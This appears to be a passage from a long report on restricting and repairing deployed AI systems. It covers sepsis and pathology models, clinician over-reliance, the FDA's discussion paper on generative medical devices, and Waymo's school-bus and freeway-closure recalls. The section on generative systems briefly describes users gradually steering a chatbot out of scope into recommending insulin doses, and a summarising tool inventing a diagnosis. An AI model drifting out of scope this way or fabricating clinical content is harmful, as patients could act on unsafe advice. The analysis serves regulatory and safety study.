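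A model's intended use is the developer's statement of what the model does, for which patients and for which staff. A sepsis model's intended use might be to estimate the risk of sepsis in adults on general wards, so that nurses know whom to check first. The developer's test results apply only to that use. US law restricts how the developer can promote the model for other purposes, but generally lets doctors use the model as they judge best.

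Software can enforce a limit only if the limit depends on something the software can read, such as the patient's age. The table gives typical examples.

| Limit | As an instruction | As a rule in the software | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible patients | Use in adults only | No score if the recorded age is under 18 | An adult has a rare condition that the developer never studied |
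| Equipment | Use with the listed scanners | The software reads the scanner type from the image file and rejects others | A listed scanner has unusual settings |
| Inputs | Check that readings are recent | No score without a blood pressure from the past few hours | A recent reading belongs to another patient |
| Purpose | Do not use to rule out sepsis | Usually none | A doctor takes a low score as reassurance |
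| Clinician review | Confirm before acting | The order stays blocked until a clinician signs | The clinician signs without checking |

A hospital can sometimes use software to enforce a developer's instruction. For example, it could program Epic's sepsis alerts to stay off during the first hour of care until the blood count is complete, as Epic advises. A limit on what the model is used for is much harder to enforce, because the doctor's reasoning happens outside the software.

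### Input checks and refusing to predict

The simplest input check compares each value with a plausible range. A temperature of 98.6 in a field for degrees Celsius fails this check. But if a nurse enters a weight of 150 pounds as 150 kilograms, the value passes because a patient could weigh that much. To catch this error, the software has to compare the weight with other information, such as the 68 kilograms recorded last month.

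A patient can also be unfamiliar to the model even though every value is ordinary. One common method measures how far the patient is from the average of the training data, allowing for how the inputs vary together:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the patient's list of inputs, μ is the average list, and Σ records how much the inputs vary and how closely they are related. Suppose two blood measurements have a correlation of 0.9. If one patient has both measurements two standard deviations above average, d² is about 4. If another has one measurement two standard deviations above average and the other two below, d² is 80. A range check would treat these patients alike, but the distance shows that the second patient's combination of measurements is very unusual, so the software can withhold a score.

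A model's predicted probability is a poor substitute for this check. In logistic regression, an extreme input pushes the probability towards 0% or 100%. If each unit of lactate adds 0.6 to the score and somebody types 40 instead of 4.0, the score rises by 21.6 and the predicted probability gets close to 100%.

Tests on hospital data have given mixed results. In 2020 Dennis Ulmer, Lotta Meijerink and Giovanni Cinà tried many methods of estimating uncertainty on patients from groups missing from the training data, and almost all did poorly. Results were more encouraging for COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego that labels unfamiliar cases "indeterminate". In its developers' 2021 evaluation, it declined to predict in about 20% of time windows for patients without sepsis and 8% for patients with it. That removes more potential false alarms than correct warnings,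 but some patients with sepsis still got no prediction.

Checking inputs alone cannot detect when their meaning changes, as happens if a new treatment makes a raised lactate less dangerous.

A model that declines to predict can also change how clinicians behave. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which 259 clinicians from nine US states made treatment decisions for patients with possible acute respiratory failure. Researchers randomly assigned 125 of them to see inaccurate predictions and 134 to have those predictions withheld. Clinicians who saw the inaccurate predictions became significantly less accurate than they were without AI, giving more unnecessary treatment and missing more needed treatment. Withholding the predictions reduced this loss of accuracy overall, but clinicians then missed needed treatment more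 often than they did without AI. Only clinicians new to AI showed this increase. Perhaps they took the lack of a prediction as a sign that the patient was well.

The experiment also gave refusal an advantage it wouldn't have in a hospital, because the researchers knew which predictions were wrong. A real system would withhold some correct predictions and show some wrong ones.

### One model, three alert thresholds

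Suppose a hospital runs a sepsis model on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis. The model gives 50 patients a risk above 20%, another 90 a risk between 10% and 20%, and another 140 a risk between 5% and 10%. The remaining 720 are below 5%. These groups contain 19, 13, 10 and 8 of the sepsis cases. The hospital can now choose among three thresholds:

| Alert threshold | Alerts | Cases caught | Cases missed | False alarms | Correct alerts |
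|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 19 | 31 | 31 | 38% |
| 10% | 140 | 32 | 18 | 108 | 23% |
| 5% | 280 | 42 | 8 | 238 | 15% |

Every row uses the same model and patients. Lowering the threshold from 20% to 5% raises sensitivity from 38% to 84% and reduces specificity from 97% to 75%. Each extra case caught adds about six false alarms when the threshold drops from 20% to 10%, and 13 when it drops from 10% to 5%.

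The choice implies a judgement about harm. If missing a case is L times as bad as a false alarm, and the predicted risks are well calibrated, the hospital should send an alert when the risk p satisfies:

p × L > 1 − p, or p > 1 / (1 + L)

A 5% threshold fits a hospital that considers a missed case 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and a 20% threshold fits one that considers it four times as bad. If each alert takes ten minutes, the 5% threshold requires about 47 hours of nurses' time and the 20% threshold about eight. A hospital that can't spare 47 hours may catch fewer cases at 5% than the table shows, because some alerts will go unanswered.

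A developer can fix the threshold, test it and report how it performs. But Epic's redesigned model needed very different thresholds at different health systems, so one fixed setting would have worked badly at some of them. Letting each hospital adjust the threshold solves this, but it also gives the hospital much of the control and the work of testing its choice. The developer can keep some control by allowing only thresholds within a range it has tested.

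### Whether clinicians catch wrong outputs

Developers often rely on a clinician to catch errors that get past the other limits. Under US law, some decision-support software falls outside device regulation if it meets several conditions, including that a professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Clinicians who can review a recommendation may not review it well, and researchers have tested how well they do by showing them wrong outputs.

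Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

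The effects are large, but the product was simulated and 30% of its suggestions in the main set were wrong. The radiologists also never read the mammograms without suggestions, so part of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping them.

A model for diagnosing lung samples did much more good than harm in a randomised crossover trial, in which pathologists worked with and without its help. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that 477 of the 5,264 assisted readings (9.1%) replaced a wrong diagnosis with a correct one. The model displayed a wrong diagnosis in only 120 readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched it in 93 of these. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the model, so those matches are not clear evidence of over-reliance. In the other 12, the pathologist had changed from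 a correct diagnosis to the model's wrong one.

Twelve is small next to 477, but the model had few chances to mislead anyone. Pathologists had been right on their own in at most 39 of the 120 readings, so in at least three out of ten of those they gave up a correct diagnosis for the model's wrong one. The benefit therefore depended on the model being right 98% of the time. If its accuracy fell in a new hospital, pathologists who were just as willing to agree with it would make many more errors.

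The trial's figures also imply that pathologists often rejected correct diagnoses from the model. About 460 assisted readings ended in a wrong diagnosis, and in about 366 of these the model had displayed the right one. Pathologists with the model were right 91% of the time, less often than the model itself.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a similar mix of help and harm in a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals. Correct AI support raised the chance of an accurate decision tenfold, which presumably means the odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold. With incorrect support, the professionals were much less accurate than they were without AI.

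Early trials of large language models, which generate text, found that doctors could gain little from a capable model. In a 2024 trial, 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, with or without access to GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

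Later trials were more favourable. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), GPT-4 improved physicians' scores on patient-care tasks in a 2025 trial, though physicians using it took longer. In a 2026 trial, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. Neither trial showed that physicians using the model reliably did better than the model alone. These results weaken the case for using clinician review to raise average accuracy, but a reviewer who adds nothing on average could still prevent a rare and dangerous mistake.

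*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on language models comes from written cases. One exception is *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial of a chatbot used before real consultations with specialists. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't, which suggests that the physicians with help weren't simply copying from the chatbot. But this doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious mistake by the chatbot.

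*AI Consilium* cites a randomised study in which deliberately biased AI advice reduced clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations of the output did not eliminate the effect. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) recommends requiring clinicians to document that they have confirmed a recommendation before it enters the record. This creates evidence that someone took responsibility, but a busy doctor can confirm a wrong recommendation as easily as a right one. Asking doctors for their own diagnosis before showing them the model's would at least preserve an independent opinion for comparison.

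### Why generative systems are harder to confine

A sepsis model accepts a fixed list of inputs and returns a number, so nobody can ask it for a drug dose. A generative system, which produces text, images or other content, may accept any question a user can type. If a hospital installs one to summarise consultations, doctors might also ask it for diagnoses. The system can also go beyond its intended use without anyone asking it to. Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, gives the example of a tool for summarising conversations that adds a false diagnosis nobody had discussed.

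The developer can instruct the model to stay on its task, but the model follows instructions because it was trained to, not because code enforces them. A separate filter can block requests or answers that are out of scope, but it will miss some and block others that are in scope. Small failure rates also add up over a conversation. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of going out of scope, a conversation with 20 replies would have an 18% chance of doing so at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰). In practice, replies are not independent, since each one responds to what came before. A patient who starts by asking what insulin does may gradually lead the system into recommending a dose.

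A stricter design lets the generative model handle the conversation while fixed rules determine the clinical decision. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes this design in UpDoc, a product for following up with patients between visits. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared UpDoc in December 2025. But the government has told MedTech Dive that the FDA has not yet authorised any generative AI device, although it has authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI component. Both accounts can be true if the FDA does not count UpDoc as a generative AI device, since fixed rules determine its clinical decisions.

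### The FDA's discussion paper

In *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper released on 18 August 2026, the FDA asks how it should evaluate such devices. The paper is not binding, and the FDA says it is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy and does not address whether the agency has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses.

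The paper suggests judging the risk of each function on two axes. One is how independently the function acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on it:

1. The function gives information without directing action, such as a risk score for a future heart problem.
2. It gives information that directs action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
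3. It takes action under a health professional's supervision.
4. It takes action autonomously.

The other axis is how much harm a wrong output could cause if someone relied on it. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would rank below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if both functions were equally independent. Advice on a poison ivy rash would rank low, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care would rank high.

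The FDA would judge an output by its function, not its label. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make a recommendation less directive, and the agency would assess whole conversations because they can drift from giving information to giving instructions. It is also considering a higher risk rating for functions aimed at patients, who may be less able to recognise a wrong answer. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) adds that the agency is concerned about systems sending too many people for urgent care as well as too few.

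The experiments on clinician review are relevant to the third position. Supervision makes a function safer only to the extent that the supervisor catches its mistakes, so a developer should have to measure how many the supervisor catches before getting credit for supervision.

The paper proposes a competency assessment modelled on how doctors qualify, because a generative system, like a doctor, can't be tested on every possible case. The developer would first run the finished product, not just its base model, through benchmarks. Innolitics lists ten elements, including clinical knowledge, consistent answers to reworded questions and deferring to a clinician when uncertain. Another element tests whether the product stays in scope when users try to trick it or a long conversation drifts, and it also counts refusing legitimate requests as a failure. The developer would then confirm the results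 under more realistic conditions, which could range from tests on old patient records or a silent trial to a full clinical study.

The analogy with doctors is imperfect because a language model may be less consistent. A doctor who passes an exam on drug doses will almost certainly give the same answer when a patient phrases the question differently, so examiners can infer a lot from a few questions. If a model is less consistent, benchmarks would need many more variations of each question to support the same inference.

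Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) highlights another idea in the paper, that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps developers get such products through FDA review, strongly supports this and argues that monitoring catches failures no earlier study could predict. But patients would be exposed to those failures until monitoring caught them, and the approach depends on someone doing the monitoring. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should keep their products working well but said "that's not always happening".

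The FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses, supports using two axes but objects that the paper gives no consistent basis for placing a product on either. It worries that the grid could become an unofficial classification system in which a small difference in how a product is described brings much heavier requirements, so that companies design around the boundaries instead of the risks. It also rejects the assumption that tools for patients are riskier, and it wants tests of specific tasks because it thinks the word "competency" suggests general, human-like ability. The objection about placement is persuasive, since the FDA describes directiveness as a continuum. The objection about competency is less persuasive, because the proposed benchmarks would depend on each product's intended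 use. Before the paper came out, Public Citizen, a consumer group, had argued for stricter oversight than the current requirements.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper also doesn't settle which generative functions count as medical devices, how much evidence each level of risk would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing classes of device. Lawyers disagree about whether the FDA could adopt the approach under current law. Mondaq's *FDA’s Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* says the approach would almost certainly need new legislation, while FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* argues that the proposals for testing before sale fit existing processes and that only the later controls may need new powers.

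Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the director of the FDA's digital health centre has said the goal is formal guidance. Covington warns that this could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but issued the main guidance only years later.

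## Correcting driving software after failures

A robotaxi company can close a road to its whole fleet within hours, but the fault that made the road dangerous stays in the software until engineers find and remove it, which usually takes weeks. Even then, the company can't know whether the fix worked until its cars have faced the same situation many more times. Between November 2025 and November 2026, Waymo's cars repeated two mistakes after the company had installed software fixes for them, first driving past stopped school buses and later entering closed freeway lanes.

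### From an incident to an update

Developers may learn of a failure from a passenger's complaint, footage from a bus camera, or the company's own monitoring. Engineers then replay the car's recording in simulation to see whether the software repeats the mistake, and look for the stage at which it went wrong. If a car drove past a stopped school bus, the perception software may have missed the flashing lights, the prediction software may have wrongly predicted that the bus would pull away, or the planner may have given the lights too little weight. Each error needs a different repair. Engineers also search the fleet's records for similar events to estimate how common the fault is.

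Engineers may repair the software by adding a written rule, changing how the planner weighs one goal against another, or training it further on examples of the situation. They then run the new version through the scenario library to look for regressions, which are faults that an update introduces or brings back. These tests can miss a fault. If an update makes the car fail in one of every 200 runs of a certain scene, and engineers simulate that scene 100 times, there is a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) that every run succeeds.

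If the tests go well, the company installs the new version on a few cars and then on more. In the last step, verification, the company counts how often the updated cars meet the situation and how often they still handle it wrong. Verification can take longer than all the other steps together.

### Repairing a learned behaviour

In a hand-written program, an engineer can sometimes trace a mistake to a single line, such as one that compares a distance in feet with a limit in metres, and correct it without affecting much else. A neural network has no single line to correct, because its behaviour comes from millions of weights, each of which affects how the car responds in many scenes.

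A made-up model with only three numbers shows the difficulty. The car has stopped near a bus, and the model calculates a score for moving off:

s = 3a − b − 1

Here a measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly the bus seems to be waiting for the car to get out of its way, and b is 1 if the bus's red lights are flashing and 0 if not. The car moves when the score s is above zero. Near a city bus that might be waiting (a = 0.5, b = 0), the score is 0.5, and the car correctly makes way. Near a school bus with flashing lights that seems to be waiting (a = 1, b = 1), the score is 1, and the car drives on illegally.

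Training on the school-bus scene lowers each number in the formula in proportion to its input. Both inputs are 1 in that scene, and the constant always counts as 1, so all three numbers fall by the same amount. After a fall of 0.4, the formula is:

s = 2.6a − 1.4b − 1.4

The school-bus score is now −0.2, and the car stays where it is. But the score near the city bus has dropped to −0.1, so the car now blocks a bus it used to let through. If the engineers train on both scenes together, training can find a formula that handles both, such as s = 3a − 2.5b − 1. To do that, they have to think of the city bus in advance, and a real network responds to far more scenes than anyone can list. Regression tests therefore have to cover behaviour that seems unrelated to the repair.

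Engineers can instead add a written rule on top of the learned model, such as "stay stopped while a school bus's red lights are flashing". Like a rule about closed roads, this rule works only if the car recognises the signals. It must also match the law, and US states differ on whether drivers must stop for a school bus on a four-lane road or a road with a median.

### The same fault in every car

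On 11 December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck a few minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and Waymo's software wrongly predicted how it would move. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) reports no injuries and only minor damage. Any other car in the fleet running that software would probably have made the same mistake.

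A software repair can reach every car in a fleet. After collisions with a pickup, Waymo updated all its cars between 20 December and 12 January, including those that had not crashed. But an update can also introduce a new fault across the whole fleet, as happened before the school-bus violations.

A company that notices a new fault quickly can return its cars to the previous software version. In October 2021, Tesla sent a test version of its driver-assistance software to a group of owners, learned within hours that it could make cars brake for no reason, and restored the old version. This works best in the first few days. Later, going back would also undo every fix in the new version, and the old version may no longer work with newer maps or hardware.

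Releasing software in stages limits the harm from a faulty update, but it also delays repairs. If a company updates its fleet at a steady pace over 12 days, the average car waits six days for the repair. In Austin, where Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses about 1.5 times a week, that delay would allow one or two more violations.

### Software recalls and recall queries

US law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to report it to NHTSA and remedy it. In a software recall, the remedy is an update, which the manufacturer can often install remotely. A robotaxi company owns its cars, so it doesn't have to notify customers.

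A recall can come long after the repair or before the final one is ready. In May 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 driving systems whose software it had already replaced between 7 November and 26 December 2024. In April 2026, it filed a recall over flooded roads when it had only limited where its cars could go. NHTSA marked that filing "Remedy Not Supplied" and required an amended report describing the final remedy.

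Filing a recall after every car already has the new software does not change how the cars drive, but it commits the company to a public description of the defect and a date for the remedy. Regulators can compare these with later incidents. If those incidents suggest that the remedy was inadequate, NHTSA can open a recall query to investigate. The query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, though opening one does not mean the agency has found that the remedy failed.

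### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

Atlanta's school district recorded its first case of a Waymo passing a stopped school bus in May 2025. By 11 November it had recorded six, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025).

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a fault that arose with a software release dated 20 August, which the company deployed widely in mid-September. The cars already had features to stop them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. A car that had stopped for a school bus would now sometimes calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the lights were still flashing. The old features and the new predictions caused the fault together, so a test of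 either alone could easily have missed it.

On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring recorded a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. Waymo later identified this as the first known event caused by the fault. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo drove around a stopped bus, passing close to students getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, reasoning that a fleet covering about two million miles a week had probably done the same thing before.

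In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that its cars were passing school buses more often and found the cause. On 30 October, an internal safety committee approved a hotfix, a repair released outside the normal schedule, which Waymo installed between 5 and 17 November. The hotfix stopped the software from prioritizing clearing the way for a bus over staying stopped.

Also on 5 November, Waymo sent the Austin school district a letter about its software updates. Government Technology's *Waymo Taxis Recalled After Passing School Bus Stop Signs* quotes the district's lawyer, who understood the letter to mean the updates were already in place. Five of the 19 violations the district had documented came after the letter. In one of those five, a car drove past a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

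The reassurance came too early, if that is how Waymo put it, because the 12-day rollout only began on 5 November. Some of the five violations may have involved cars still running the old software. The last citation Waymo linked to the fault was on 14 November, three days before it finished the update.

The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. on school days. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had done so, whether it had a software fix and whether it planned a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, and the company filed it for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, but it refused to suspend service. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports Waymo's view that the 17 November update had already made its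 cars better than human drivers in these situations.

The violations continued. On 19 December, a Waymo in Austin drove through an opposing lane as a child prepared to cross to a waiting bus, according to Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. On 12 January, a car passed a bus after a remote agent wrongly told it that the bus's signals were off. Two days later another passed a bus on a special-needs route, as the NTSB notes. By late January the totals had reached 23 in Austin and nine in Atlanta, which gives roughly this division:

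| School district | Violations up to 17 November 2025 | Later violations, to late January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 19 | 4 |
| Atlanta | 6 | 3 |

The division is approximate. Austin's first 19 come from a letter written around 20 November, so one or two may belong in the second column. Atlanta's later three are the difference between two published totals.

The remedy probably reduced the number of violations in Austin. Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* gives the earlier rate as 1.5 a week. At that rate, the district would have recorded about nine violations in the roughly six school weeks between 20 November and 23 January, but it recorded four. If the rate had not changed, a count of four or fewer would happen about one time in 18.

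Still, the August release can't have caused every violation. Atlanta's earliest violations happened before it, and the one on 12 January involved a human mistake. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, but the two districts had recorded about 25 violations by then. Some of the others may have had the same cause without leading to a citation. The rest would need other repairs, which may be why the hotfix also included what Waymo calls "other enhancements" around school buses.

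In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Carnegie Mellon safety expert Philip Koopman dismisses Waymo's claim of a "material improvement", writing that one is "easier to get when you're 10x worse than you need to be". He also points out that the incidents did not stop. Koopman is right that a relative improvement doesn't show whether the cars are now good enough. A car that is ten times worse than it should be can improve by 80% and still be twice as bad as it should be. But Waymo has not published how often its cars passed buses they should have stopped for, so it is unclear whether they were really ten times too bad.

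On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the agency did so because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date. Most violations in the school districts' published totals came before that date, so NHTSA must be counting different incidents. If its count includes all 25 or so of the earlier violations, it must also include at least 26 later ones. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the totals are confidential in the agency's summary, which lists only eight citations from Austin.

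The update may have helped even though a majority of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished the update, and about 35 school weeks passed between then and the query. At a constant weekly rate, about 80% of the incidents in those 44 weeks would have come after the update. "A majority" could mean anything from just over half, which would suggest a large improvement, to nearly all, which would suggest that the problem had got worse.

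### Testing whether a repair worked

Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Waymo, when asked, said it has "received no citations since March 2026". How much this shows depends on how many stopped school buses the cars encountered and how often a violation would have led to a citation.

By the rule of three, a company needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure to show with 95% confidence that its cars fail less than once in 1,000 encounters. If the cars fail once during the test, it needs about 4,700 encounters, and if they fail twice, about 6,300. Citation counts are therefore weak evidence of how often cars fail unless the number of encounters is also known. Four citations in 400 encounters would be a failure rate of 1%, while four in 40,000 would be 0.01%.

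Waymo could probably complete such a test quickly. Its chief safety officer said in January 2026 that its cars handled "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". If that means at least 2,000 a week, the cars would have had about 40,000 encounters in the 20 or so school weeks from the end of March to early November. If they received no citations in that time, the citation rate would be below about 1 in 13,000, which would be very good.

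However, many violations never lead to a citation. Waymo found the event of 22 September through its own monitoring, and police had issued no citation for it. If only one violation in 20 led to a citation, the upper bound on the violation rate would be about 1 in 670. Waymo's figure may also include buses that were driving normally, which would not test the software. NHTSA is counting incidents, so it could have found violations after March even if Waymo's statement about citations is accurate.

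Waymo could measure the update's effect better with the recordings it has. It could count every encounter with a stopped bus whose lights were flashing, have people review a random sample, and publish the number of failures before and after the update. If the cars encountered the same number of these buses in both periods and the update made no difference, each failure would be equally likely to fall in either period. With ten failures before the update and three after, a result at least that good would occur by chance only about 5% of the time. A company therefore needs far fewer encounters to show that a repair helped than to show that failures are now rare.

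Before release, engineers can test a repair by replaying the known violations with the new software. The software should pass all of these tests, but that is weak evidence that the repair works, because the engineers designed it around those incidents. It helps to set some incidents aside and not look at them until the repair is finished. Engineers can then vary the scene by changing the number of lanes, the distance to the bus or the moment when a child steps out.

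The National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services has used surveys to estimate that American drivers pass school buses illegally about 42 million times a year. That makes Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers plausible. But neither that estimate nor Waymo's figure is a rate per encounter, so nobody outside the company can check the claim.

### Closed lanes on freeways

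Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. It knew that construction could be a problem. One of its engineering directors says in Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that construction and police activity can be different on freeways.

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered a planned construction zone. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it tracked planned closures. Then on 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones of a closed lane and into active construction, bringing the total to 13 incidents. A passenger on one such trip told CBS News that the car sped up in the construction zone and that police chased it.

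Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. Its safety board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall on 8 June. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed on 17 June for 3,871 vehicles, gives two possible causes. The cars failed to recognise the construction zones, or prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the zones, or both. Better recognition of cones would not correct the second cause, which resembles the school-bus fault in that a reasonable goal took priority over a more important one.

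The remedy addressed both causes. It helped the car recognize construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. According to Waymo's amended report, filed on 2 July, the company began installing the software on 16 June, began returning to freeways on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June.

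Waymo later expanded its freeway service to more places, including Austin in September, and the incursions then resumed. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The three-car incursion on Route 101 near Burlingame happened on 5 November. In the Interstate 280 incident the next day, an officer had to swerve in front of the Waymo to slow it down, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

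California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department said new incidents had occurred despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrective actions. It will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations. Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide the same day but is still testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel (Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

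Of the 24 closed-lane incidents, 18 happened on four days: five on 19 April, seven on 18 May, three on 5 November and three on 9 November. That clustering is hard to reconcile with Waymo's description of the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". When the software mishandles a closure, every car that reaches it is likely to make the same mistake until the company intervenes.

This clustering also makes a repair harder to verify. If ten Waymos drive past each closure, 3,000 encounters without a failure cover only 300 closures, and the fleet could still fail at as many as 1% of closures. To test the next remedy, Waymo and the department should count how many different closures the cars have handled, across different layouts of cones, signs and lights. The roughly three months between the return to freeways and the first of the newly reported incidents are little evidence of success without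 the number of closures the cars met in that time.

On 19 November, Waymo filed a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles over how they handle closed freeway lanes, but it had not finished a remedy. It filed a second recall the same day over manual traffic control, such as a police officer's hand signals. The Straits Times reports that the second recall followed a collision in which a Waymo vehicle obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had already completed the software update for that recall on 6 November.

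### Why restricting use is faster than repair

The dates of these faults show how much longer a repair can take than a restriction.

| Fault | Restriction on use | Software repair |
|---|---|---|
| Passing school buses | None during school hours, despite requests | Complete 56 days after the first known event; violations continued |
| Flooded roads | Same day | Unfinished when Waymo filed its report 16 days later |
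| Freeway construction, May 2026 | Next day | Complete after 42 days; cars entered closed lanes again by October |
| Closed freeway lanes, autumn 2026 | 41 days after the start of the reported incidents | Unfinished on 20 November |

To restrict use, a company only needs to know roughly where the danger is. It can take its cars off all freeways without knowing whether they failed to detect traffic cones or gave them too little weight. If the restriction is too broad, the company loses some business but can lift it later. To repair the fault, however, engineers have to find the cause, change the software without breaking anything else, and test the result.

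But even a quick restriction has to wait until someone decides to impose it. In November 2026, Waymo waited until the day of California's ban to impose one, and three more cars entered closed lanes between the Burlingame incident and that decision. Restrictions can also disrupt service. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that losing freeways could significantly change the routes, length and cost of rides in California.

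Waymo had some reason to refuse Austin's request. The district proposed a suspension of more than eight hours a day, and many passengers would have travelled instead with human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally. If Waymo's cars were better than human drivers around school buses, the suspension could have led to more violations overall. But Waymo was relying on a repair it had only just finished installing. A suspension of a few weeks, until Waymo could publish a failure rate per encounter, would have been a reasonable compromise.

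### A repair that held and one that NHTSA questioned

Waymo's software fix for collisions with gates and chains seems to have lasted. In May 2024, NHTSA began investigating 22 reports of Waymo's cars behaving unexpectedly or possibly breaking traffic laws, including 17 collisions, some with gates, chains and similar barriers. Waymo updated its fleet's software in late 2024 and filed a recall of 1,212 driving systems in May 2025. NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025, after the repaired software had been on the road for more than six months.

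NHTSA's decision is weaker evidence than a published failure rate would be, but there are good reasons this repair might last when others didn't. A closed gate doesn't move, so engineers can test the car against one repeatedly on a track. The car also doesn't have to predict the gate's behavior, whereas the correct response to a school bus or a freeway closure depends on signals, nearby people and what other vehicles are about to do.

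In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than two million cars after NHTSA found that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. The remedy was a software update that added more prominent warnings and further checks on the driver. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a recall query because of crashes in updated cars and the results of its own early tests. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part.

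Tesla could install the update remotely, as Waymo does, but the remedy worked only if drivers changed their behaviour. Engineers can replay a recording to confirm that the new software warns the driver sooner. They need data from drivers who have the update, including those who have turned part of it off, to find out whether the driver looks up.

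## Correcting medical models after deployment

A robotaxi company can test a repair by replaying a recorded failure with the new software. A medical developer has only a record of what happened to the patient, and staff may have treated that patient because of the old model's alert. Faults in medical models are also harder to notice. A car in a closed freeway lane is plainly in the wrong place, but a model whose risk estimates have become 30% too high still produces believable numbers.

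### Signs of drift in inputs and outputs

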